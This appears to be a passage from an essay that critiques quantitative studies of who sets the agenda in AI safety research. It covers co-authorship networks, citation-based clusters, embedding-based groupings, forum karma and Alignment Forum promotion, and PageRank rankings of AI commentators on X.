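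The result for the companies is informative, but it doesn't show who leads. Even if authors had formed teams at random, the network could still be connected, and people with several affiliations could perhaps still play much of the role they do.

### Choosing a canon by hand

The students wanted the papers that practitioners consider canonical. They started with landmark papers and found others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked their list against four other sources: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Harvard syllabus by Boaz Barak, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

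One commenter thought 200 papers was quite a small sample. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers by itself, and the commenter estimated that adding the papers listed by similar organisations would bring in 400 to 500. The students agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check and said they planned to try one eventually. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the picture of a fragmented field, which is reasonable given how many irrelevant papers *Mind the Gap!* included by using them.

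A larger collection would also help show whether well-connected authors are better at setting the agenda, if it included papers that nobody put on a reading list. The 200 papers here entered the canon because people already treated them as important, so all of them have had some success in setting the agenda.

### How surprising is 95%?

A group of authors is connected if a chain of co-authors links every pair of them. The students describe their network as "densely connected", but a network can be connected without being dense, as in a long chain of people who have each written with at most two others.

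In other fields, the share of authors in the largest connected group varies a lot. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, found shares between 57% and 93% in seven networks from physics, biomedicine and computer science. He suspected that the 57%, for computer science, was low because the database was missing many papers. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, found a share of only 19% for research on human-AI teaming, which studies people and AI systems working together. They searched the Scopus database for variants of that phrase and ended up with 966 publications by 2,860 authors, 540 of whom were in the largest group. They describe the field as severely fragmented.

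How the papers were chosen explains part of the contrast. If an analyst finds ten papers by looking up one prominent researcher, that researcher connects everyone who wrote them. Roytburg and Miller cited this kind of distortion as one reason for leaving preprints out of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, because they would have had to find them by following links between people. Searching for a phrase has the opposite effect and can miss connections. Two specialists in human-AI teams may have written five papers together about robots, but the search misses those papers if they never mention teaming.

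The size of the largest group also depends on how many years the data cover. In Zhou and Karaman's data, it includes 19% of authors across all years but 4.4% for 2025 alone. The LessWrong post combines eleven years.

Even without these effects, large teams would connect most of the authors. In *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, Newman, Strogatz and Watts worked out what happens when people join teams at random. If a person writes $\mu$ papers on average and a paper has $\nu$ authors on average, the share $S$ of people in the largest connected group satisfies

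$$S=1-e^{\mu\left(e^{-\nu S}-1\right)}$$

This version assumes Poisson distributions, which purely random joining would produce. It also includes people who joined no paper, so one has to remove them before comparing the result with real data.

The result for 200 papers and 1,815 authors depends on how many of the papers an average author wrote, which the post doesn't give. With random teams, an average of 1.1 would put about 75% of authors in the largest group, 1.15 would put 92% there, and 1.2 would put 97% there. The share rises quickly because the teams are large. At 1.2 papers per author, a typical paper has about eleven authors, and only one of them needs to have written another of the papers to connect all eleven to the wider network. The real distributions are surely less tidy, but random teams could easily produce a share of 95%, so that figure is poor evidence of a close community.

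For human-AI teaming, the same formula gives about 87% by chance, but the actual figure is 19%. Either the authors mostly write with the same few people, or the search missed many of the papers that connect them.

### Clusters that come with the data

Co-authorship networks also have high clustering because they link every pair of authors on a paper. A ten-author paper creates 120 triangles of co-authors, and a 50-author paper creates 19,600. Anyone with only one paper in the collection and at least two co-authors has a clustering coefficient of 1, even if those co-authors never spoke to each other.

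Zhou and Karaman report a transitivity of 0.82, which they take as a sign of tight collaborative circles. Transitivity is a clustering coefficient for the whole network. It measures how often two people who share a co-author have also written together. Its expected value in the random-team model is $1/(1+\mu)$, or about 0.6 for their data, so most of the 0.82 would be there even if authors had chosen their teams at random.

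Newman, Strogatz and Watts made this comparison for several real networks. Among directors of large US companies, the model predicted clustering of 0.590 and the actual value was 0.588, so board membership accounts for essentially all of the clustering. For physicists, it predicted 0.192 and the actual value was 0.452. Newman suggests that the excess in science arises because researchers introduce their collaborators to one another, move in the same circles or work at the same institution.

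In the LessWrong post, academic and company authors appear as distinct clusters on the map. Some of these clusters may be little more than single papers, because a paper written entirely inside one company adds a dense clump of authors with the same colour. The students don't compare their clusters with a null model, so it is unclear how much separation would remain after accounting for this effect.

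### The weight of a large paper

A 50-author paper creates 1,225 ties and a two-author paper creates only one, so analysts often give each tie on a large paper less weight. The students gave each pair of authors on an $n$-author paper a tie of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ and called this Newman's weighting, but Newman's rule is $1/(n-1)$. He reasoned that a scientist divides their time among their $n-1$ co-authors, and he added up each pair's ties over all the papers they wrote together.

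| Authors on the paper | Tie per pair, students' rule | Total per author, students' rule | Tie per pair, Newman's rule | Total per author, Newman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.02 | 1 |

Under Newman's rule, the weights of an author's ties always add up to the number of papers they co-wrote. Under the students' rule, one 50-author paper adds as much to an author's total as seven two-author papers. One argument for a milder discount than Newman's is that members of a ten-person team may all know each other well. But a milder discount favours people who work in big teams, and the 200 papers average at least nine authors each.

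The choice of weighting rule can change who looks central. Newman treated a weak tie as a long distance. Under his rule, two people on a 50-author paper are 49 times as far apart as two people who wrote a paper as a pair. Under the students' rule they would be only 7 times as far apart, so shortest paths would run through large papers more often, which would tend to raise their authors' betweenness. It's unclear from the post whether its betweenness scores use the weights at all. If they don't, everyone on a 50-author paper is one step apart, which favours large teams even more.

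In Newman's physics data, experimentalists in large groups always had the shortest average distance to everyone else when he ignored the weights. When he included them, a theorist with only three collaborators ranked fifth out of about eight thousand, because the theorist had strong ties to all three and they were very well connected.

### People with more than one affiliation

Fewer than 10% of the authors have several affiliations across their papers in the collection, but this group makes up over 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of the group changed jobs in mid-career, often between a university and a company. Their large share of the high-betweenness authors is the main evidence that a small group of people who changed institutions connects the field.

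The two percentages are compatible only if far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors are above the 75th percentile. A tenth of all authors is about 181 people, while 60% of a full quarter would be about 272. The group above the 75th percentile can be this small when many authors have the same score. Many probably score zero, because an author with a single paper has co-authors who are already tied to one another, and so has a betweenness of zero. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the group above it consists of everyone with any betweenness at all. This group can have at most about 300 members.

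Differences in the number of papers people wrote weaken the finding that those with several affiliations are overrepresented among authors with high betweenness. An author needs at least two papers in the collection to have any betweenness, and usually needs at least two to show a change of affiliation. Suppose that 300 authors have two or more papers, and that 180 of them have changed jobs. These 180 are 9.9% of all authors but 60% of those who could have any betweenness, even if changing jobs makes no difference to anyone's position in the network. The students report that the overrepresentation holds at whatever threshold one chooses. But a person with ten papers has had more chances both to change jobs and to connect different teams, so the number of papers could still explain the pattern. A better test would compare people who changed jobs with people who didn't but wrote the same number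 of papers.

Some ties may also have lapsed over the eleven years. Someone who wrote with a Berkeley colleague in 2016 and an Anthropic colleague in 2024 connects the two in the network, though they may have lost touch with the Berkeley colleague by then. Newman used only five years of papers so that the network would stay roughly the same throughout.

Movers could still be important for agenda-setting, because someone who joins a company may bring their research questions along. The map shows who moved but not what their new colleagues studied next. An analyst could check for this influence by comparing the topics those colleagues worked on before and after the move.

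### Universities at the centre, companies at the edge

For the map of institutions, the students used a different rule. If a paper has $a$ authors from one institution and $b$ from another, the tie between the institutions is $\ln(1+ab)$. A ten-author paper split five and five gives a tie of 3.26, while a nine-to-one split gives 2.30. The idea is that five people on each side make a closer partnership than one person working with a team of nine.

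But the rule does not discount ties when a paper has many institutions. If twenty institutions contribute one author each, every one of them gets nineteen ties of 0.69, or 13.2 in total, four times as much as either partner gets from the five-five paper. A paper written within one company produces no ties to other institutions, so a company that published thirty papers without outside coauthors would have an eigenvector centrality of zero, behind a university with one author on one of the broad collaborations.

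Elite universities dominate the top of the students' ranking, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind rank much lower. The students read this as a sign that the companies are insular, which seems right. But the ranking doesn't show that universities lead the field. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that safety research is increasingly moving out of universities and into companies and non-profits. The article also reports that Hendrycks, a critic of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), blamed its popularity partly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership". This is only his opinion, but if he is right, a company near the edge of the co-authorship map has helped decide what many others study.

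A former OpenAI employee also told Transformer that the company's review of publications affected which projects people were willing to take on. A manager can influence a research agenda in this way without writing any papers.

The universities' lead may also partly reflect how authors list their affiliations. The commenter who mentioned MATS pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, so a university may be credited with work done elsewhere. The students accepted this could be a problem and added that fellows might list the university where they are doing a degree. They said they would check how common it was.

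They report an assortativity of 0.087 for institutions, which means that universities, companies and non-profits show almost no preference for collaborating with their own kind. They take this as support for the idea that collaboration across institutions keeps the AI safety field connected. However, a network of institutions leaves out ties between colleagues at the same institution. If a company writes nine papers in-house and one with a university, all of its ties in the network are cross-sector. Companies that avoid working with their competitors would lower the number further. Assortativity can therefore be close to zero even when companies are very insular.

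*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), by contrast, examines preprints from AI research as a whole and finds that academics and company researchers write together far less often than random mixing would predict, even after allowing for team size. AI safety may be an exception, but the two studies measure mixing differently. The preprint study compares the authors on each paper, so it counts an in-house paper as evidence of separation, while such a paper has no effect on the students' assortativity. Calculating assortativity for the 1,815 authors would be a fairer comparison. It would also test the students' claim that the network is made up of dense clusters of the same type, which is hard to reconcile with a value near zero.

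Another commenter suggested adding citations, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Thieser replied that the two of them had seriously considered it but couldn't find a convincing way to adjust for each paper's age, and that it is often unclear whether a citation expresses approval. They chose co-authorship partly because they were "focused on collaboration structure rather than influence".

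## Maps built from citations and from forum posts

Citations are a better proxy for influence than co-authorship, because a researcher can cite a stranger. They also have a direction and a date. A program can also map a literature from its text, grouping articles on similar subjects even if none of them cites another. Analysts have used both methods to produce lists of leading names in AI safety, but in most of these lists the leaders are whoever published the most.

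### Grouping papers by who cites whom

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of the world's research literature from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The map's nodes are papers linked by citations, and a program groups them into clusters by community detection. They looked for clusters on interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research is meant to keep systems from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one.

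They took keywords from three overviews of the field and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers matched a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 papers per cluster, they cut the list to 13. They then judged a random sample of papers from each and dropped any cluster where less than 40% looked relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total, less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in AI clusters.

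The method can find papers that use none of the keywords, but it also brings in work with other aims. Much of the reward learning research, for example, was about making robots more responsive to their users. Judging relevance was also difficult. For one reward learning cluster, the share of relevant papers is 81% in one of the study's tables and 56% in another.

The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign. The two most-cited papers in the robustness clusters, from 2014 and 2015, were among the first to describe the problem. These clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017.

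This is some of the best citation evidence of agenda-setting, because two papers described a problem and thousands of others then addressed it. The rapid growth of machine learning wouldn't explain why so much of the robustness work went into this one problem. Toner and Acharya suggest that its prestige may have led researchers to neglect related problems.

### New papers in old clusters

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now runs a public version called the Map of Science, with nearly 92,000 clusters. Since December 2025, it has grouped papers by both their citations and the similarity of their titles and abstracts. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters, the Leiden algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity. Different runs can put the same paper in different clusters, so ETO first screens out papers with too little information. To help form the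 clusters, a paper must be more than 1,000 days old, cite at least one other paper and have at least one citation itself. Papers more than four years old also qualify if they cite at least ten others. ETO then adds each paper it screened out to the cluster with which that paper has the strongest connection.

ETO last regrouped the papers in December 2025, so those published after about March 2023 had no effect on how the clusters formed. If researchers first took up a question in 2024, ETO had to place their papers in clusters on older topics. The map is therefore badly suited to identifying who set a recent agenda.

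The map lists top authors and organisations for each cluster, but ETO's *Documentation* defines them as those with the most articles in the past five years. A person could therefore be a top author even if no one in the cluster has cited them. A separate list of "core" articles does take into account how often an article cites others in its cluster.

ETO also advises against using the map to research individual people or to explain how a field's participants and ideas changed over time. The clusters are a snapshot that a later regrouping can replace. Toner and Acharya's clusters no longer existed in their original form by the time their study came out.

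### Leading countries and organisations

ETO has another tool, the Research Almanac, for countries and organisations. According to its *Documentation*, the Almanac counts an article once for every country where at least one author's organisation is based, so a paper by nine people in Texas and one in Tokyo counts equally for the United States and Japan. The same rule applies to organisations.

The first two rows below come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*, and the last row has the current figures from ETO's *AI safety* page. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10% of articles from each year.

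| Years covered | AI safety articles | US share | US share of top-cited | Organisation with most top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 58% | Google |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 44% | Carnegie Mellon |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the US count and share) | 21% | 30% | Tsinghua |

In the latest data, China is second with 12% of all articles and 16% of the top-cited ones. Carnegie Mellon has the most articles overall (646, compared with Tsinghua's 588), but Tsinghua has the most top-cited articles (145, compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126).

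At least part of the apparent halving in the US share comes from changes in the data. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 US articles for 2018–2023, but the figure for 2019–2024 is 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count, because annual US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which may account for some of the difference. ETO warns against using the Almanac alone to decide which countries or organisations are ahead.

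The definition of AI safety causes a further problem for identifying who sets agendas. ETO's *How we define AI safety* is broad, including bias, explainability and robustness, but it excludes research agendas. Articles that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for future research are also less likely to qualify. This is reasonable for measuring research output, but it means that a paper that leads a hundred other people to study a new problem may not count as AI safety research.

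How papers are credited can also change which organisation ranks first. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three large machine learning conferences and found 2,328 on AI safety. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of them. When the post credits each paper only to the organisation that seems to have led it, DeepMind falls to 42, behind the mentoring programme MATS with 48.

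Most of the recent growth in these conference papers came from outside the organisations usually associated with AI safety. In 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had a verified connection to one of the safety organisations or funders on the post's list. Researchers elsewhere may still have taken their questions from those organisations. Analysing citations between the two groups, which the post suggests as future work, could help show whether they did.

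### Agreement, criticism and habit

ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* uses citations as a proxy for the quality of papers. But people cite work for many reasons. Toner and Acharya came across a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, which fell outside their main analysis because fewer than half of its papers were about AI by CSET's measure. The most-cited work in it, by a wide margin, is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. Many AI researchers are sceptical of the book, so some of them probably cite it to disagree.

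The roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) is fourth. Toner and Acharya think many papers cite it only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract thought is easier for computers than seeing or walking. Someone who cites the book for that reason may have no interest in the rest of Moravec's argument.

Researchers can also cite a paper out of habit. In the interpretability clusters, a 2014 paper on visualising the inside of image-recognition networks has more than twice as many citations as any other. Toner and Acharya describe it as the go-to reference. Once a paper has that status, researchers may cite it in their opening paragraphs because everyone else does.

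A critical citation can still be evidence of agenda-setting, because a paper attacking Kurzweil's forecast takes up Kurzweil's question. A habitual citation is weaker evidence, because the citing paper might have addressed the same question without the cited one. An analyst could read the text around each citation and count only the cases where the later paper takes up a question from the earlier one, but this would be slow, and authors don't always say where their questions came from.

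### Five groups of similar texts

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) examines the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Because much of the discussion about AI safety takes place outside journals and conferences, the team collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, along with blogs, books, newsletters, wikis and transcripts of talks and interviews. The material was so uneven that the team limited its main analysis to the forum and arXiv.

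They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each article's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the same kind of list to compare texts. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first few paragraphs. Articles on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then sorted the articles into five groups with a method called k-means, which starts with five centre points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

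| Cluster | Articles | Most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) |
| Alignment foundations (basic concepts and theory) | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) |
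| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), Gordon Worley (11) |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) |

This map shows which texts are similar and includes no ties between people. Two authors can be next to each other in the table without having read each other's work. The embedding contains some indirect information about citations, because SPECTER's developers used citations to train it, but that information doesn't show who cited whom in this collection.

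Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clusters is partly subjective. They also labeled each cluster partly by looking at who wrote the most in it, so the labels aren't independent evidence that these people lead those subjects. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, although the two sources supplied only 2,845 articles.

Forum posts and research papers also count equally, though a post can take an afternoon and a paper with experiments can take a team many months. Theoretical work tends to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv, which may explain much of the gap between Armstrong's 154 articles and Steinhardt's 20. Dario Amodei isn't among the five most prolific authors in any cluster, yet *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on which he is first author, is the second most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's cluster on AI risks.

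The choice of source also affects which subjects look important. Alignment foundations, Garrabrant and Demski's subject, is the largest of the five clusters here, but the closest category in the 2026 count of conference papers, agent foundations, has only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers.

### A fall in papers that came from the collection

When Kirchner and colleagues plotted articles by year, the number from arXiv dropped sharply after 2019 while the number from the Alignment Forum kept rising. They suspected that the arXiv drop came from how they had collected the papers. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand, so they could easily have missed recent ones.

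To find more alignment papers, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the ones they already had from 1,679 other papers cited in them. On papers held back for testing, its AUC was 0.75, meaning it gave a random alignment paper a higher score than a random cited paper about three times out of four. It also rejected papers on quantum physics and accepted most Alignment Forum posts. They then ran it on arXiv's whole AI section and kept everything that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the fall disappeared, and the number of alignment papers on arXiv seemed to be growing as fast as the number of forum posts.

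They were probably right that the fall wasn't real, but the size of the recovered growth is much less certain. The AI section was growing quickly, so even a steady rate of false positives would have produced a rising line. The training data may have made this worse, because a cited paper is usually older than the one citing it, and the classifier could have learned partly to recognise recent papers. The team found that the map partly reflected publication dates, so the embeddings do contain information about age. Hand-checking a sample of the added papers from each year would show how much of the growth was real.

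Errors like these can affect who looks influential as well as how fast the field seems to grow. If a collection includes little material from after 2019, people who entered the field later will look marginal however much others discuss their work.

### Votes, comments and links

The forums also record how readers respond, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't use those records to form their clusters. An analyst could study what people voted for, what they commented on and which earlier posts they linked to.

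Votes on LessWrong don't all count equally. Users collect points called karma when others vote for their posts and comments. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal vote is worth one point, or two from someone with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth between 1 and 16 points, depending on the voter's karma:

| Voter's karma | Value of a strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
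| 1,000 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Six strong votes from people with 25,000 karma therefore add as much to a post's score as normal votes from 60 newcomers. The system resembles eigenvector centrality in that approval counts for more when it comes from someone who has received a lot of approval. But the weight grows much more slowly, since multiplying a voter's karma by 500 raises their strong vote only from 6 points to 16.

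One LessWrong commenter recalled that the weighting was partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. If so, the system deliberately gives established members more control over what others see. The Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement seeking the most effective ways of doing good, adopted the same system, and its users have argued about it. *Revisiting the karma system* objects that a relatively small number of people can influence which discussions are most visible, and that this makes groupthink worse. Toby Tremlett, commenting on *Poll* in April 2025, replied that people with high karma tend to have good taste in posts, and that he rarely saw strong downvotes used to suppress good content. These views are compatible, since a small group could choose well and still set everyone else's agenda.

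Gatekeeping on the Alignment Forum is more direct. Every post there automatically appears on LessWrong too, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes it, according to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put the number of people who could promote posts at about 50 to 100. These members are gatekeepers in much the same sense as the well-connected organisations that Carpenter studied. Their choices also affected Kirchner and colleagues' data, which included Alignment Forum posts in the clusters but used some 28,000 LessWrong posts only as a baseline.

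Promotion to the Alignment Forum could be a useful measure because members use it to decide what other researchers should see. An analyst could pair LessWrong posts that had similar topics and scores but of which only one was promoted, then check which was followed by more posts on the same question. Members might have picked the better posts, so this wouldn't fully establish cause, but it would come closer than counting an author's articles. The two sites also keep separate karma scores. A post with a high LessWrong score and a low Alignment Forum score may have interested the wider readership more than the specialists.

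Comments are probably a better measure of agenda-setting than votes, because they show that people discussed a post, even if they disagreed with it. But 80 comments could come from two people having a long argument, so an analyst should count commenters as well as comments.

Links between posts are the closest equivalent to citations, and an analyst could use Kleinberg's hub and authority scores to distinguish influential posts from reading lists that point to them. The analyst would have to adjust for time, since older posts have had longer to collect links and LessWrong's mix of topics changed after ChatGPT appeared. Links can also be ambiguous, as citations can, because an author may link to a post just to define a word. Both links and comments miss what researchers tell each other in private.

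### Career advice and prizes

Some influence leaves no link or citation. In a qualitative study, Ahmed and colleagues describe the people and organisations concerned with AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four areas of its activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

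A hypothetical computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI on an online forum. The student decides to work on reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company. By the time the student publishes anything, the community has already influenced which problems they consider important. Their papers might cite only technical work from the past two years. A citation map would then connect them to other engineers and omit the book, the forum and the campus group.

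Prizes can set an agenda even more directly, because a sponsor announces a question and offers money for answers. If fifty people enter, the sponsor has got all fifty thinking about the question, including those who never publish their entries. The winning paper may cite nothing the sponsor wrote.

Ahmed and colleagues' evidence helps identify these routes but can't show how much influence passes through them. The student is an illustration, and some people who seek career advice about AI safety will already have decided to work on it. The study also mostly leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so it can't show whether AI safety relies more on forums and prizes than they do. One way to measure the routes' influence would be to ask new researchers when they first became interested in their current question and what they were reading then, and compare their answers with the works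 they cite.

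## A ranking of AI commentators on X

AI researchers also argue on X, where follows record who wants to hear from whom. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (September 2026) describes how people in the industry debate and explain AI news on X, and sometimes break it there before other media report it. That month, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in a thread about his safety concerns that got over 100 million views. Another Anthropic employee added that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade. According to Axios, the two posts started a "ferocious news cycle" about the dangers of scaling AI. This is agenda-setting in McCombs and Shaw's sense because the posts drew attention to the danger, regardless of what readers concluded about it.

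But AI enthusiasts are a tiny part of X's users, and X had fewer daily mobile users in January 2026 (125 million) than Meta's rival site Threads (141.5 million). A person could therefore be central to AI discussion on X and still be unknown to the public.

In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) tried to find out who has authority in this circle. Brooks ranked the X accounts, and Dupuis studied discussion on two other sites.

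Brooks started with about 50 accounts that he considered firmly focused on high-quality AI discussion. He repeatedly expanded the network using data on whom accounts follow, scoring accounts with PageRank. A language model then scored each account's relevance to AI from up to 1,000 of its posts. Brooks removed organisations and anyone with over 300,000 followers to produce a leaderboard of individuals, and made a separate one for organisations.

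### How PageRank scores an account

Imagine someone browsing X who opens an account at random, then picks one of the accounts it follows, then one that the second account follows, and so on. Every so often they get bored and start again from a random account. An account's PageRank is the share of time they spend on it in the long run:

$$p_i=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j\in F_i}\frac{p_j}{k_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of accounts, $F_i$ is the set of accounts that follow $i$, and $k_j$ is the number of accounts that $j$ follows. At each step the browser carries on with probability $d$, usually 0.85, and starts again otherwise. (An account that follows nobody needs a special rule, such as always starting again from there.)

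PageRank, like eigenvector centrality, gives a follow more weight when it comes from a high-scoring account, but it also divides each follower's score among everyone they follow. If two people have the same score, a follow from the one who follows 100 accounts is worth 50 times as much as a follow from the one who follows 5,000. This makes sense if people who follow few accounts choose them more carefully, but less so if they follow few because they hardly use the site.

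In the seeded version, also called personalised PageRank, the browser always starts again from an account on a chosen list:

$$p_i=(1-d)\,s_i+d\sum_{j\in F_i}\frac{p_j}{k_j}$$

With $m$ seeds, $s_i$ is $1/m$ for each seed and 0 for everyone else. A seed gets some score just for being on the list, and other accounts get a score only if a chain of follows leads from a seed to them.

Suppose there are four accounts. A and B follow each other, and C and D follow each other. The first three rows below use this network. In the last row, A also follows C.

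| Where the browser starts again | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any account | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| A only, and A also follows C | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

C and D score zero when A is the only seed, although they are in exactly the same position as A and B. The two pairs score equally when A and C are both seeds. The follow network is the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of seeds.

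In the last row, one follow from A makes C the top account, ahead of the only seed. C and D follow only each other, so once the browser reaches them, it moves back and forth between them until it restarts. A small group whose members follow only each other can therefore rank very highly if a single well-placed outsider follows one of them.

### How the first fifty accounts could affect the ranking

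Brooks doesn't say which version of PageRank he used. If he used the seeded one, his 50 accounts could have influenced the scores much as A does in the example. Suppose AI safety and AI ethics had equally large communities on X, with the same pattern of follows, and 40 of the 50 seeds came from safety. If no follows crossed between the communities, safety accounts would have 80% of the total score because they had 80% of the seeds. If one follow in ten crossed, safety would still have 64%. Ordinary PageRank would give each community 50%.

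The ordinary version wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the seeds also affect which accounts get into the data. If Brooks had started from A in the original four-account network and added whomever each account follows, he would have found B and stopped, leaving C and D with no score. Because following goes one way, the search would also miss someone who follows all 50 seeds and has a large audience if no account already found follows them.

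So a high rank means roughly that an account has authority among people whom Brooks's chosen accounts follow, directly or through others. This is useful for finding good sources on AI, which was Brooks's aim, because a reader who trusts the seeds has some reason to trust the people they follow. Project Lens, a website that applies seeded PageRank to likes and retweets on Twitter, deliberately uses the dependence on seeds to let people see the world from different perspectives. This dependence is a problem only when someone reads one perspective as a ranking of the whole debate.

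The choice of seeds may have made little difference. The real network is far better connected than four accounts in two pairs, so many different starting lists might lead to the same few hundred people. An analyst could test this by rebuilding the network from a random 25 of the 50 seeds and comparing the top 100 with the original. Those seeds would still reflect Brooks's taste, so a better test would also ask an AI ethics researcher and an open-source developer to pick 50 accounts each. People who ranked highly from all three lists would have a much stronger claim to be central. Such tests have become harder to run since X ended free research access to its data.

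Part of the ranking may also reflect who set the agenda years ago, because few people regularly unfollow accounts they no longer read. As Axios points out, AI researchers were already an influential part of Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who attracted many researchers as followers in 2018 and has said little of interest since may still have most of them.

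### Who the filters remove

Brooks used the relevance score to avoid filling the list with generally popular accounts that say little about AI. Kleinberg had the same problem when his search for pages on Java returned Amazon Books. Using a language model is a sensible way to handle this problem, since the model can distinguish an AI researcher from an actor who once posted about chatbots.

But the score covers the quality of an account's AI posts as well as their quantity, and quality is a matter of opinion. A model might, for example, treat technical language as a sign of quality and mark down a union organiser who writes about the working conditions of people who label training data. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, Brooks doesn't report checking the model's judgements against people's.

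The follower cap has a bigger effect, because it removes some of the strongest candidates for a study of agenda-setting. Brooks excluded very large accounts because he considered them too popular to add anything to a map of a niche. That was probably right for his purpose, since readers already know of people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. But the cap also excludes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has well over 300,000 followers. Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in an X post in 2025, and Axios credits him with helping to name one of the defining trends in how companies adopted AI. An analyst studying agenda-setting would want to find someone who can get both specialists and the public talking about a new idea.

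Digg, which relaunched in May 2026 as an aggregator of AI news, also used X to choose whom to follow. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, it follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media whom it found through X's social graph, and Altman was at the top of its list. Altman could not appear on Brooks's leaderboard because he has millions of followers. The two lists don't contradict each other, because Brooks ranked people's standing within a specialist circle after removing its most famous members.

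Digg's list could also help create the influence it measures. If the site chooses stories based on what those 1,000 people discuss, being central on X gives them some control over what Digg's readers see.

A fixed cap can also remove people from the ranking because they became more influential. A researcher with 280,000 followers might rank near the top one year, gain 30,000 more by starting a debate that everyone joins, and be excluded the next. An alternative is to keep everyone and calculate the share of each person's followers who are in the AI network. Celebrities would have a very low share, while someone like Karpathy would presumably have a higher one. This would account for irrelevant fame without excluding people who are famous for their work on AI.

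It also matters whether the analyst applies the cap before or after calculating the scores, which Brooks doesn't specify. Suppose a famous person follows only 20 little-known researchers. The researchers benefit from that follow if the analyst calculates the scores and then hides the famous account, but not if the analyst deletes the account first.

He found it "kind of funny" that, on the leaderboard for organisations, the start-up Thinking Machines and the machine learning conference NeurIPS both rank above the account of Meta's AI division. This is the only result he comments on, and it illustrates how PageRank works. Meta is vastly larger than Thinking Machines, but its size doesn't help its ranking if well-regarded accounts would rather follow the start-up. The ranking doesn't show that Thinking Machines has more influence over what researchers work on, since many people may follow a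 new company just to find out what it is doing.

### Five camps from 400,000 posts

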